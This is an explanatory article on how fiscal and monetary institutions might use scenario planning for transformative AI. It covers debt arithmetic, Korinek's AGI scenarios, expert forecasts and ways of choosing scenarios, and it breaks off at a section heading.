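# Scenario planning for transformative AI in fiscal and monetary institutions

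## Baselines, scenarios and what human-level AI would change

Scenario planning for transformative AI is the practice of working out in advance what a budget office, finance ministry or central bank would face if artificial intelligence changed growth, work and incomes on the scale of an industrial revolution. So far it is mostly a proposal, which the economist Anton Korinek put to policymakers in 2023. These institutions plan around a baseline projection, which is one central path for the economy or the budget and usually assumes that laws and policies stay as they are. Whether relying on a baseline is a problem depends on its purpose and on which past patterns economists build into it.

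### What a baseline is for

The best-known baseline comes from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that supplies the US Congress with budget figures. CBO projects revenue, spending, deficits and debt for the coming decade, assuming that current tax and spending laws generally remain in force. In February, CBO (2026) projected that federal debt would rise from 101 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026 to 120 per cent in 2036. The baseline is a benchmark for measuring the effects of new legislation, so it does not have to predict what Congress will do. When a committee approves a bill, CBO estimates how much the bill would change spending or revenue relative to the baseline, and the budget committees can use that estimate to enforce their rules.

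Congress needs a single baseline to compare bills from the same month, and that baseline has to stay out of politics. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the agency does not try to predict how Congress might amend existing law, and where the future is uncertain it typically aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Aiming for the middle matters for AI because an upheaval with a one-in-ten chance of happening barely moves the middle of the range, however large the upheaval would be. Economists call such an upheaval a tail risk, meaning an outcome they judge unlikely but so large that it matters for decisions today.

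In Britain, the law pushes the official forecaster towards a single number. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a statutory duty to judge whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal mandate, which at present requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending by 2029-30. In October, the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) projected that the government would meet the mandate with £15 billion to spare. Receipts and spending each exceed £1.5 trillion by the end of the same forecast. Borrowing could be £50 billion below the central path if productivity growth is half a percentage point higher, or £40 billion above it if growth is half a point lower. The OBR describes its work on uncertainty as being as important as the central forecast, but the central forecast still determines whether the government passes.

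Forecasters also have to choose what counts as "unchanged policy". For its fifty-year projections, the OBR assumes that income tax thresholds will rise with earnings, although the default in law is that they rise with prices. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (OBR, 2026) estimates that with price indexing, receipts excluding interest would reach 47 per cent of GDP in 2075-76 instead of 41 per cent, and a full-time worker on the minimum wage would start paying the 40 per cent rate in the late 2060s. On the OBR's baseline, government debt climbs from about 95 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to about 300 per cent, a path the OBR says no country could stay on. Under either assumption, the projections measure how much would have to change rather than predict what will happen.

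Central banks, by contrast, use projections to set interest rates. A rate change takes a year or more to work through to prices, so rate-setters respond to the inflation and unemployment they expect, and a central forecast gives the committee something specific to debate. Rate-setters also need an estimate of the neutral interest rate, or r*, which is the real (inflation-adjusted) rate at which monetary policy neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

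### One changed number, or a different economy

AI usually enters official projections through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a firm produces more with the same staff and the same machines, its TFP has risen. The standard accounting splits growth as follows:

$$\text{output growth} = \text{TFP growth} + s_L \times \text{labour growth} + (1 - s_L) \times \text{capital growth}$$

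Here $s_L$ is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work; the rest goes to owners of capital. Forecasters commonly hold $s_L$ fixed.

A sensitivity analysis changes one assumption of a baseline and recalculates the results. CBO's long-term baseline assumes that TFP in the business sector outside farming grows by 1.1 per cent a year on average, which already includes a small allowance for AI. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) raise that rate to 1.6 per cent, using CBO's own earlier results as a guide to the effects. The sector makes up about three-quarters of the economy, so the extra half point adds 0.38 points to GDP growth directly. Firms also invest more, and GDP ends up about 5 per cent higher after ten years and 16 per cent higher after thirty. Federal debt, which reaches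 175 per cent of GDP after three decades in the baseline, is 39 points lower. Most of that reduction (30 points) occurs because spending other than interest lags behind the faster-growing economy, which future Congresses may not allow.

CBO publishes smaller exercises of the same kind every year. Its *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) examines four changes, each of which would on its own add between $166 billion and $379 billion to ten-year deficits that already total $24.4 trillion. CBO calls these cases "scenarios", as the OBR does when it varies productivity growth, but planners who use the term more strictly would call them sensitivity analyses.

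A scenario, in that stricter sense, is an internally consistent account of one possible future, used to work out consequences rather than to forecast. Raising TFP growth to some large number and recalculating would not describe an economy in which machines do most of the work, because wages, profits, employment, interest rates, tax receipts and benefit claims would all change together and affect one another. Dynan and colleagues go part of the way towards such an economy in the most severe of their four cases. TFP grows a full percentage point faster than in the baseline, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points, the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4 points, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Most people still have jobs in that case, and machines are far from doing most of the work, but changing a single number is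 already not enough to reproduce it.

Scenario planning means preparing decisions against several such futures at once. A stress test is narrower and has a pass mark. It takes one severe but possible version of the machine economy, such as one in which salaries collapse within a few years while interest rates climb, and checks whether the government could still stabilise its debt, or whether banks with large mortgage books would stay solvent. Such tests are routine for ordinary shocks. *A Guide and Tool for Projecting Public Debt and Fiscal Adjustment Paths* (Acosta-Ormaechea and Martinez, 2021), a technical manual from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), includes a spreadsheet with preset shocks to run against a baseline and a separate slot for user-defined scenarios.

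People often confuse artificial general intelligence (AGI) with transformative AI. AGI is AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Transformative AI is AI powerful and widespread enough to change growth, work and incomes on the scale of an industrial revolution. AGI is defined by capability, but transformation also requires diffusion, meaning use in firms and public bodies. A country could have AGI for years and see little effect in its national accounts if firms reorganised slowly or regulators kept the systems out of hospitals and courts. AI short of AGI could also transform an economy if enough employers used it for enough tasks.

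JPMorgan estimated that steam engines took 61 years to have a discernible effect on productivity, electricity 32 and the internet 15, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* The bank expected AI to take seven. A budget office therefore has to guess both how the technology will develop and how quickly it will spread, and evidence about the first is of rather little use in predicting the second.

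### The debt equation

Whatever the scenario, its consequences for public debt run through one piece of arithmetic. Next year's debt is this year's debt, plus interest on it, minus the primary balance, which is revenue minus all spending other than interest. Divide by next year's GDP, which is this year's GDP times one plus the growth rate, and the result is the path of the debt ratio, government debt as a percentage of GDP:

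$$b_{t+1} = b_t \times \frac{1+r}{1+g} - pb_{t+1}$$

Here $b$ is the debt ratio, $r$ the average interest rate on the debt, $g$ the growth rate of GDP and $pb$ the primary balance as a share of GDP. Both $r$ and $g$ must include inflation, or both must exclude it.

Real figures show it at work. In March CBO's director, Swagel (2026), in *Testimony About the Budget and Economic Outlook*, gave a debt ratio of 100.6 per cent for 2026 and a primary deficit (a negative primary balance) of 2.3 per cent of GDP for 2027. The dollar amounts in the same table imply an interest rate of about 3.5 per cent and GDP growth, including inflation, of about 4.4 per cent. So:

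$$100.6 \times \frac{1.035}{1.044} + 2.3 = 99.7 + 2.3 = 102.0$$

CBO's own figure for 2027 is 102.1. The difference comes from rounding and a small amount of borrowing not included in the deficit. The economic growth rate exceeds the interest rate here, so existing debt falls by almost one percentage point relative to GDP, but the primary deficit adds more than that.

The gap between the two rates, $r - g$, is the interest-growth differential. A positive differential pushes the debt ratio up, and when debt is high, even a small one has a large effect. In an example from CORE Econ's *Public debt*, an open economics textbook, a country with debt of 100 per cent of GDP, an interest rate of 4 per cent, growth of 3 per cent and a primary deficit of 1 per cent sees its debt ratio rise by about 2 points in a year. If the interest rate were 3 per cent and growth 4 per cent, the ratio would stay the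 same.

Faster growth from AI would not necessarily solve the debt problem, because $r$ may well rise along with $g$. CBO expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does, and Dynan and colleagues calculate that if rates did not move, debt after thirty years would be lower by a further 12 per cent of GDP. The OBR leaves interest rates unchanged in its own faster-productivity case. The two forecasters therefore make different assumptions about $r$ even for a shock of half a point or less. AI would also affect the primary balance through taxes and benefits, which are the parts of the baseline that depend most on past experience.

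### What forecasters borrow from the past

The first assumption that baselines take from the past is steady growth. The OBR's baseline has TFP growing by about 1 per cent a year. Its optimistic alternative, 1.3 per cent, is the British average for the three decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and its pessimistic one, 0.2 per cent, is the average since. The fan charts in its October forecast, which show how wrong the central path might be, are also based on the size of past errors. There is a good case for relying on the past. Dynan and colleagues cite work by the economist Charles Jones showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as one major technology after another arrived. But all of those technologies still needed people to work with them. If AI could replace those people, a country could add to its workforce by building more computers, which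 has no historical precedent.

The UK's labour share has also been stable. The OBR notes that it has stayed at around 55 per cent of GDP since the mid-1980s, throughout the spread of computers and the internet. The usual explanation, which the OBR takes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that automation removes some tasks from workers while new tasks appear that need them. The new tasks helped workers because machines could not do them. By definition, AGI could do both the old and the new intellectual tasks, leaving only physical work, and work where customers insist on a human being, to hold the share up. That might be a good deal of work, especially while robots remain clumsy or expensive, but it is no reason to expect the share to stay at 55 per cent.

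Forecasters also rely on tax revenue moving with GDP. US federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP in six decades, and CBO's figure for 2026, 17.5 per cent, is close to the fifty-year average of 17.3. This is partly because Congress tends to cut taxes when revenue rises. It also depends on the mix of incomes staying roughly the same, because governments tax different incomes at different rates. In the OBR's long-term figures for the UK, the average effective tax rate is 46 per cent on wages and salaries and 27 per cent on profits. If 10 per cent of GDP moved from wages to profits and tax law stayed the same, the UK Treasury would lose about 1.9 per cent of GDP a year, even with no fall in output.

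The loss is not certain, however. Dynan and colleagues find that if the gains from AI go entirely to the richest fifth, with the split between wages and profits unchanged, US debt falls by 49 percentage points of GDP instead of 39, because the average federal tax rate on that group is 25.9 per cent, against 20.6 per cent for all households. Revenue could therefore grow faster or slower than GDP, depending on who receives the new income and in what form, and a baseline with constant shares leaves out both possibilities.

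Central banks use unemployment as a sign of slack, meaning workers and equipment that the economy could use but currently doesn't. In an ordinary downturn, high unemployment indicates that demand is too weak and that lower interest rates would bring people back into work. Unemployment also matters for forecasting wages. In October the OBR judged that the latest rise in energy prices would feed into wages less than the 2022 rise did, because a looser labour market leaves workers with less bargaining power. In the severe scenario from Dynan and colleagues, unemployment and GDP growth rise together because capital has taken over the work. People without jobs would still have little bargaining power, so high unemployment would probably still point to weaker wage pressure. But it would no longer indicate idle capacity, because the economy would already be producing what it can, and cheaper credit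 might pay for more machines before it brought anyone back into work.

The central bank could not rely on its old estimate of the neutral rate either. Dynan and colleagues point out that an AI boom might raise interest rates through heavy investment in computing and energy, or might attract foreign capital that holds them down.

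## Who has asked for AGI scenarios, and the argument for them

The first prominent request that economic policymakers plan for AGI was *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek 2023), published in December 2023 in *Finance & Development*, the IMF's magazine. Korinek argued that nobody could know how far or how fast AI would advance, so governments should prepare for several outcomes at once. Economists in and around the IMF have since repeated the request. They make a strong case for analysing AGI but a weaker one for acting early on the analysis, partly because governments cannot diversify the way investors can.

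### Korinek's three scenarios

Korinek began with two views of the human brain. In the first, there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can learn, so when machines take over simple work, people move on to harder work, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. In the second, the brain is a computing device with finite capacity, so there is a limit to how complex a task people can do. Once machines reach that limit too, there is no harder work for people to move on to.

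In Korinek's business-as-usual scenario, human abilities have no upper limit. AI automates some cognitive work, and the people it displaces find jobs that are, on average, more productive. If there is a limit, AI may eventually reach it, and in his other two scenarios AGI arrives after twenty years and after five. In a model he built with the economist Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first in all three scenarios, then collapse in the two with AGI while output rises rapidly.

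Korinek called himself highly uncertain and gave each scenario a probability of more than 10 per cent. These are floors, and they rule out very little. They are compatible with a nearly 80 per cent chance of business as usual, and equally with a nearly 80 per cent chance of AGI within five years. He asked policymakers to stress-test their economic and financial frameworks in each scenario, reform whatever would fail, and appoint teams of experts to keep revising the odds. (Confusingly, he called the twenty-year case his "baseline", which is not how a budget office uses the word.)

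In the five-year case, AGI arrives in December 2028, two years from now. Britain's fiscal mandate currently applies to 2029-30, which would be the first full financial year after AGI. In the United States, CBO's current ten-year projections would still have almost eight years to run. In the twenty-year case, AGI arrives in 2043, after those projections end but well within the thirty- and fifty-year projections on which budget offices base their warnings about debt.

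The five-year scenario assumes that AGI arrives and has its full effect on labour by the same date. The full effect on labour looks less likely to arrive on time than AGI itself. Korinek listed obstacles that could delay AGI's use, from chip shortages to regulation, and he expected societies to choose to keep some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

### From a magazine article to an IMF Note

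Korinek returned to the subject in September 2024, in a paper for a conference that the IMF organised with the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think tank in Washington. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, wrote that rigorous preparation for AGI "will require scenario planning", and explained why past growth might stop being a guide. Since the Industrial Revolution, output has depended on technology, capital and labour:

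$$Y = A \, F(K, L)$$

Here $Y$ is output, $A$ technology, $K$ capital and $L$ labour. Firms can build more capital but they cannot build more workers, so labour has been the scarce ingredient, and wages have risen along with output. With AGI, the equation becomes:

$$Y = A \, F(K, L + M)$$

The new term, $M$, stands for computing power and robots that can do whatever a worker can. Firms can keep adding to $M$, so labour is no longer scarce, and a worker ends up worth about as much as a machine that could do the same job. The crucial assumption, expressed by the plus sign, is that workers and machines are perfect substitutes in physical as well as intellectual work. In a footnote, Korinek conceded that robots able to do any human task would probably take more than five years, which puts the complete version of his five-year scenario beyond 2028. He added that the policy problems he described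 would be relevant even if full AGI did not come soon.

In 2026 he made the case on the Peterson Institute's blog with Era Dabla-Norris, a deputy director of the IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department, in *AI Futures: Planning for Transformative Scenarios before They Hit*. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) extended that discussion in an April IMF Note, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on a workshop the IMF had held with Korinek's research initiative the previous December. They conclude that policymakers cannot assume any single "baseline" AI future. Their recommendations about what to include are tentative. Fiscal analysis "could" include scenarios in which the labour share falls and stays down, and central banks "could" allow for interest-rate changes having less effect on the economy than they do now. They are firmer that regular updates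 "should" keep the scenarios in line with the latest AI.

None of this is IMF policy. A notice on the Japanese edition of Korinek (2023) says that articles express their authors' views and not necessarily the IMF's, and the Note has a similar disclaimer covering the Fund, its Executive Board and its management. The Fund's managing director makes a more limited case in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva 2026), advising governments to re-examine their medium-term plans because AI could reduce labour income and erode the tax base. But an ordinary sensitivity analysis can handle the growth effect she mentions, which is perhaps half a percentage point a year over the next decade.

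Outside the IMF, the request has become part of a broader call to prepare. In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the statement in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The organisers called for research and for new policies and institutions, a less specific request than Korinek's call for stress tests.

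Korinek was one of the four organisers of that statement and co-organised the IMF workshop. He is on leave from his university at Anthropic, an AI company with an obvious interest in the subject, though he said in a talk at the Bank of England in June that the views were his own (Korinek, 2026, *Transformative AI*). The signatories also included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). A finance minister might fairly wonder how many independent voices there are, but there are at least some. British officials drew up their own AI scenarios in 2023, and departments have since used them to stress-test policies, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, draws lessons from 26 games about economic disruption from AI, also to help policymakers prepare.

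### What the experts disagree about

All these requests rest on the same argument. Experts disagree too widely for a government to rely on a single view, as it does when it has only one plan. Being unprepared for AGI would do far more harm than preparing for it unnecessarily, and the analysis takes few resources.

The disagreement is wide, but the most quoted comparison exaggerates it. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 per cent over ten years with scenarios from Korinek in which GDP grows by up to 18 per cent a year. They could both be right, because Acemoglu was estimating what realistic adoption would add in the near term, while Korinek was working out what would follow if AGI existed.

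The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* provides better evidence because it reports a survey that put the same questions to everyone: 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave the chances of three descriptions of AI in 2030 coming true. In the "rapid" one, AI does most intellectual and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this description, which is close to AGI with robots added, a 14 per cent chance on average. They gave 47 per cent to a "moderate" description, in which AI can finish coding jobs that would take a person five days.

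Their economic forecasts were more modest than those probabilities suggest. The median economist expected US GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, a little more than most government forecasts. If AI progressed rapidly, the median forecast rose only to 3.5 per cent, though that would still make the economy 25 per cent larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. In that case, the economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. But they were very unsure, and their 80 per cent ranges for growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1 per cent to 7 per cent.

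In a survey reported in a working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Most of the disagreement was about the economic effects. The two AGI scenarios in Korinek's original design differ only in when AGI arrives, so they don't cover this larger source of disagreement. A planner who takes the survey seriously would want at least two scenarios with the same AI capabilities but different economic effects, which is roughly what the IMF workshop used.

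### How soon AGI might arrive

The shortest forecasts now have AGI arriving earlier than in Korinek's aggressive case, at least for office work. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for its "AI 2027" scenario. On 10 November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

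Their largest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If AI is speeding up the work of improving AI, simple extrapolations from the past give dates that are too late.

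The group's dates have moved a great deal, however. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained that by April the median forecast of one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed very little. The METR estimate came three months later and implied a speed-up that even the group's most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance. A finance ministry that had tied its plans to these dates would have rewritten them three times in a year.

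The economists' 14 per cent by 2030 is far below the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 per cent before 2028. Definitions explain some of the gap, because the economists were judging a future with capable robots, while the forecasters were judging one that needed only capable software. Timing probably explains some more, because the survey closed in February. Profession explains less than one might expect, since the AI experts in the survey gave moderate or rapid progress a 62 per cent chance and the economists gave it 61 per cent.

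All of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, firms and public bodies would still have to adopt the systems, and most of the sceptics focus their arguments on this step.

### Why growth might stay ordinary

The sceptics' best evidence is the 150-year record of steady growth that Dynan and colleagues cite. Several economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey added that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth. Korinek's answer, the plus sign in his equation, is a good one if AI can replace people at nearly everything. If AI can replace them at most things but not all, the tasks it can't do could hold back growth, so the old record may remain a decent guide.

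A bottleneck is a task that production requires and AI cannot do. Suppose that half of all working time goes to tasks AI can take over and half to tasks only people can do, and that every product needs both in fixed proportions. If AI did its half instantly and at no cost, and everyone moved to the other half, output would double and then stop rising. More generally, Barhoumi and colleagues say that enormous productivity in the automated tasks may translate into modest overall growth. They list energy, work that requires physical presence, and coordination within organisations among the likely constraints.

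A doubling of output would still add about 7 percentage points to annual growth if it took ten years, and about 2.3 if it took thirty. Bottlenecks limit how far output can rise, while diffusion determines how quickly it gets there, so in this example sceptics would also have to assume slow diffusion to predict ordinary growth.

Economists in the survey saw reason to doubt extremely rapid growth because earlier technologies were slow to produce economic gains, and because power plants and data centres take years to build. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a "patient" camp, which includes Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Its members expect unreliable systems and the difficulty of reorganising firms to slow adoption considerably. They also expect basic limits in the current technology to slow progress. In the spring, Barhoumi and colleagues saw little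 sign in real interest rates that investors expected extremely rapid growth soon, which gives the sceptics some support.

Some of these arguments go out of date faster than others. Acemoglu's low estimate in 2024 was based partly on his judgement that AI could not yet do many of the exposed tasks reliably, and such judgements need frequent revision. The time it takes to build a power station or reorganise a hospital changes much more slowly.

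### Can a government hold a portfolio?

Korinek's central analogy was the investment portfolio. He wrote that economists have long recommended a portfolio as the best response to uncertainty, so it would be unwise to "put all eggs in one basket". An investor who cannot tell which of two companies will succeed buys some shares in each, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. The purchase does not normally affect which company succeeds.

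Most policy does not work like this. A country has one income tax at a time, and its central bank sets one policy rate. Parliament cannot enact four-fifths of a tax system for ordinary growth and one-fifth for an economy without wages. Policies also interfere with one another. A tax on computing power might raise a lot of money if machines did most of the work, but under business as usual it would discourage investment that makes workers more productive. In the survey, 46 per cent of economists opposed such a tax. Governments also influence how likely each scenario is, because their rules help determine how quickly hospitals, courts and banks adopt AI.

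A government bets on a single baseline when it makes commitments that only work if the baseline is roughly right, such as pensions financed from taxes on wages, or a fiscal plan that meets its target by a margin of £15 billion. But Congress can compare two bills against CBO's projections without believing the projections.

Korinek's recommendation resembles buying an option, which in finance means paying a little now for the right to act later. His example is a small basic income that the government could scale up if wages fell. The payments would do little at first, but the government would have working records, software and legal authority when it needed them. The size of the payments matters because the economists in the survey expected a full universal basic income to cut labour force participation by 2 percentage points.

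Another approach is to look for policies that would be worth having in any scenario. The Carnegie Endowment recommends better data, along with trials of job training and of wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when displaced workers take lower-paid jobs. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, assesses 24 policies across degrees of disruption from mild to extreme and favours a phased "least regret" strategy. Least-regret planning generally judges each policy by how much worse it could turn out than the best choice for whichever future arrives. This is useful for AGI because planners don't have to agree on the probability of each scenario, and there is no such agreement. But the DeepMind strategy is built around a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income falls below a threshold, and the expense makes it hard to describe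 as low-regret.

Governments could hedge against a fall in revenue from taxes on wages by owning shares in AI companies. If AI moved income from wages to profits, the shares would probably gain value as that revenue fell. If AI fell short of expectations, the state would lose money on the shares but keep its tax base. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, discussed public stakes in leading AI companies at workshops this year, and some of the American participants objected to the idea.

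### What preparation would save, and what it costs

Korinek's case for moving before the evidence is in rests on speed. Steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt and AI may give them a few years, he argued when the July statement came out, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". One can write the underlying reasoning as a condition. Preparation is worthwhile if

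$$p \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the probability of the scenario, $C$ the cost of preparing, and $L$ the loss that preparation would prevent. At the economists' 14 per cent, preparation pays if it would prevent a loss about seven times its cost. At 1 per cent, the loss would have to be a hundred times the cost.

$L$ should include only the damage from an AGI transition that preparation can prevent, though people tend to include all of it. At the Partnership on AI's workshops, many participants worried that the solutions they had discussed would be inadequate for the faster of the two futures they examined. If they are right, $L$ could be small even though the disruption would be huge.

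Governments can also improvise. In March 2020, the US Congress passed about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks. But the Treasury could borrow very cheaply that spring, and it might not be able to during an AGI transition. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that real interest rates could rise as soon as investors expect rapid growth, before it arrives. A government with high debt would then pay more interest just as it needed to support people who had lost their jobs. Some work is also hard to improvise even when borrowing is cheap, such as writing a new tax law or building a payment system that reaches people without employers.

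The condition is easy to meet for analysis, as opposed to reform. Barhoumi and colleagues based their scenarios on a one-day exercise with about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts, and the Note came out about four months later. The UK Treasury would lose 1.9 per cent of GDP a year if a tenth of GDP moved from wages to profits. If scenario work helped a government recover even a tenth of that by reforming taxes sooner, the extra revenue would be many times the cost of the staff.

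For the same reason, scenarios can be useful even if the sceptics are right. Korinek's business-as-usual case is roughly the future they expect, and officials are only being asked to work out the others as well. Some prominent sceptics seem comfortable with that. Acemoglu signed the July statement. Charles Jones, whose work on steady growth supports the sceptical case, co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Its scenarios run from "modest", where AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, to "extreme".

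This reply has limits, because no budget office can model everything that could happen. AGI is worth modelling because of the probabilities that experts assign to it, and the case would weaken if those fell to a fraction of a per cent. The reply also supports only the analysis. A sceptic can agree to a stress test and still refuse to redesign the tax system over a 14 per cent chance, which seems reasonable as long as the redesign is costly and the government could still complete it in time if it waited.

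Even the analysis takes more than one workshop. Korinek wants standing teams that revise the odds as AI develops, and a small finance ministry may not have the staff for that. Scenarios also carry a political risk. A government that dislikes its debt projections could use a scenario with 7 per cent growth to justify borrowing more, and it would then be less prepared for ordinary growth than if nobody had drawn up the scenario.

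## Choosing the scenarios

A budget office that agrees to model AGI still has to decide which futures to model. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, foresight for technology governance has no standard framework, and practitioners tend to use whatever helps with the decision at hand. Four exercises since late 2025 made quite different choices.

| Exercise | Number of scenarios | What differs | Horizon | Probabilities | Policy |
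|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barhoumi and colleagues, IMF workshop | 2 | Speed of diffusion | Five years | None | Frozen, then responding |
| Forecasting Research Institute, survey | 3 | AI capability | 2030 and 2050 | Yes | Left to each respondent |
| Government Office for Science, UK scenarios | 5 | Six uncertainties | 2030, with a sketch to 2040 | None | No UK response |
| Partnership on AI, July workshop | 2 | Pace of AI and its effect on jobs | 2030 | None | Participants propose actions for 2026 |

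### How many scenarios

A single scenario takes the least work and quickly gets people talking about consequences. Earlier this year the Windfall Trust, an organisation that works on the economics of AI, brought more than 40 economists, technologists and policy specialists to the Peterson Institute to discuss one version of 2030. In that scenario, described in the trust's *Brief #13*, growth has nearly doubled, but underemployment has risen from 8 to 14 per cent and has reached graduates too. Participants expected unrest and falling fertility, and doubted that retraining would be enough. But a single scenario replaces one expected future with another, so planners can't tell from it whether a policy is good in general or only in that version of 2030.

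Two scenarios allow that comparison, and a third adds a middle case that readers tend to treat as the forecast. SEACEN's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Monetary Policy*, a blog post from a training centre for Asian central banks, proposes three. In the first, AI diffusion is limited and central banks could keep their current models with minor updates. In the second, automation is broad but uneven. In the third, transformative AI would force central banks to revise basic macroeconomic relationships. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines AI progress with trends in talent to produce four scenarios, an even number, so there is no middle case.

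The British government has the most systematic way of choosing scenarios. For its first set, in 2023, the Government Office for Science drew on more than 70 experts and identified five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gives $2^5 = 32$ combinations. Officials checked every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. This procedure makes it harder for authors to write up only the futures that come to mind first, and it lets readers see the rejected combinations.

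Five scenarios suit a document that every department will use, but they are a lot of work for a finance ministry, which has to run each one through an economic model, a tax model and a debt projection. Testing four possible reforms against five scenarios takes twenty sets of projections, and varying the interest rate adds more. Two or three scenarios are more realistic, and a small ministry could take them from a larger set. The Government Office for Science encourages departments to do this and to add the detail that their own field needs.

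### What should differ between them

Scenarios can differ in what AI is able to do, in how fast people adopt it, or directly in what happens to the economy.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined its scenarios by AI capability. Its three descriptions for 2030 cover research, problem-solving, creativity, robotics and the ability to act independently, and it told respondents that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay actual use. Capability is convenient to vary because AI specialists can judge it and outsiders can check it against new systems. But it leaves a wide range of economic outcomes open, so a budget office modelling the "rapid" scenario would still have to choose between a sluggish economy and a boom. When the institute pooled the economists' individual ranges for that scenario, the 80 per cent range for annual growth to 2030 ran from 1.2 to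 6.4 per cent, and the range for the share of adults in the labour force ran from 53 to 64 per cent.

Dynan and colleagues avoided that problem in their long-term budget cases by setting the outcomes directly. With this approach, the modeller doesn't have to settle any argument about AI first, but could combine outcomes that cannot occur together, such as soaring profits and a collapse in the spending that pays for them. Officials also can't tell from outcomes alone which developments in AI would suggest that the scenario was coming true.

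The British set mixes the approaches, and its 2026 revision made the mix more useful. The 2023 version treated job losses as part of AI adoption, but the new one separates the two, so a scenario can have widespread use of AI with few job losses. In two of the five scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI has nearly the same capabilities and can do most of what a remote worker does. In the first, firms use it mainly to produce more, people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment is stable and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In the second, firms replace staff, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Weak consumer spending cancels almost all the expected growth, much of the profit goes abroad, and the government collects less income tax while paying out more in benefits.

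For a finance ministry, this pair is the best starting point in the British set because it shows that the same technology can produce two very different budgets. The two scenarios also differ in how many companies control the leading systems and how well countries cooperate, so comparing them doesn't isolate a single cause.

The Government Office for Science acknowledges a gap in its five scenarios. They generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, so none combines very capable AI with firms that barely use it. One of the IMF's two scenarios comes close to that combination.

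### Five years or thirty

A short horizon is useful for studying the dangers of the transition. Barhoumi and colleagues point out that many financial weaknesses could appear well before the economy settles into a new state, for instance if share prices adjust to expected growth before it happens. Most fiscal targets and political careers also extend only about five years ahead.

The effects on debt and pensions take longer to build up. On the forecasts of economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, rapid AI progress would add only about 4 per cent to GDP in the first five years, but 25 per cent by 2050. The economists' forecasts of labour force participation under slow and rapid progress differ by 2.2 percentage points in 2030 and 4.2 points in 2050. A planner who stopped at 2030 would miss most of the change in GDP and about half of the change in participation.

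Short scenarios can also end before much of the fiscal effect appears. In Transformation Economy, AI reaches the decisive level in 2029 and the detailed story ends in 2030, so it covers roughly the first year of the shock. Tax receipts would hardly have had time to react. Transformation Economy sketches the years to 2040 only briefly, and cautions that outcomes become much more uncertain over that period.

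Planners could get around this by counting years from the arrival of the technology instead of using calendar dates. Year zero would be the year AI became able to do most office work. A finance ministry could then work out the first five years in detail and use simpler assumptions to extend the path to year thirty. It would also have less to rewrite each time forecasters changed their predicted date for AGI.

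### Whether to attach probabilities

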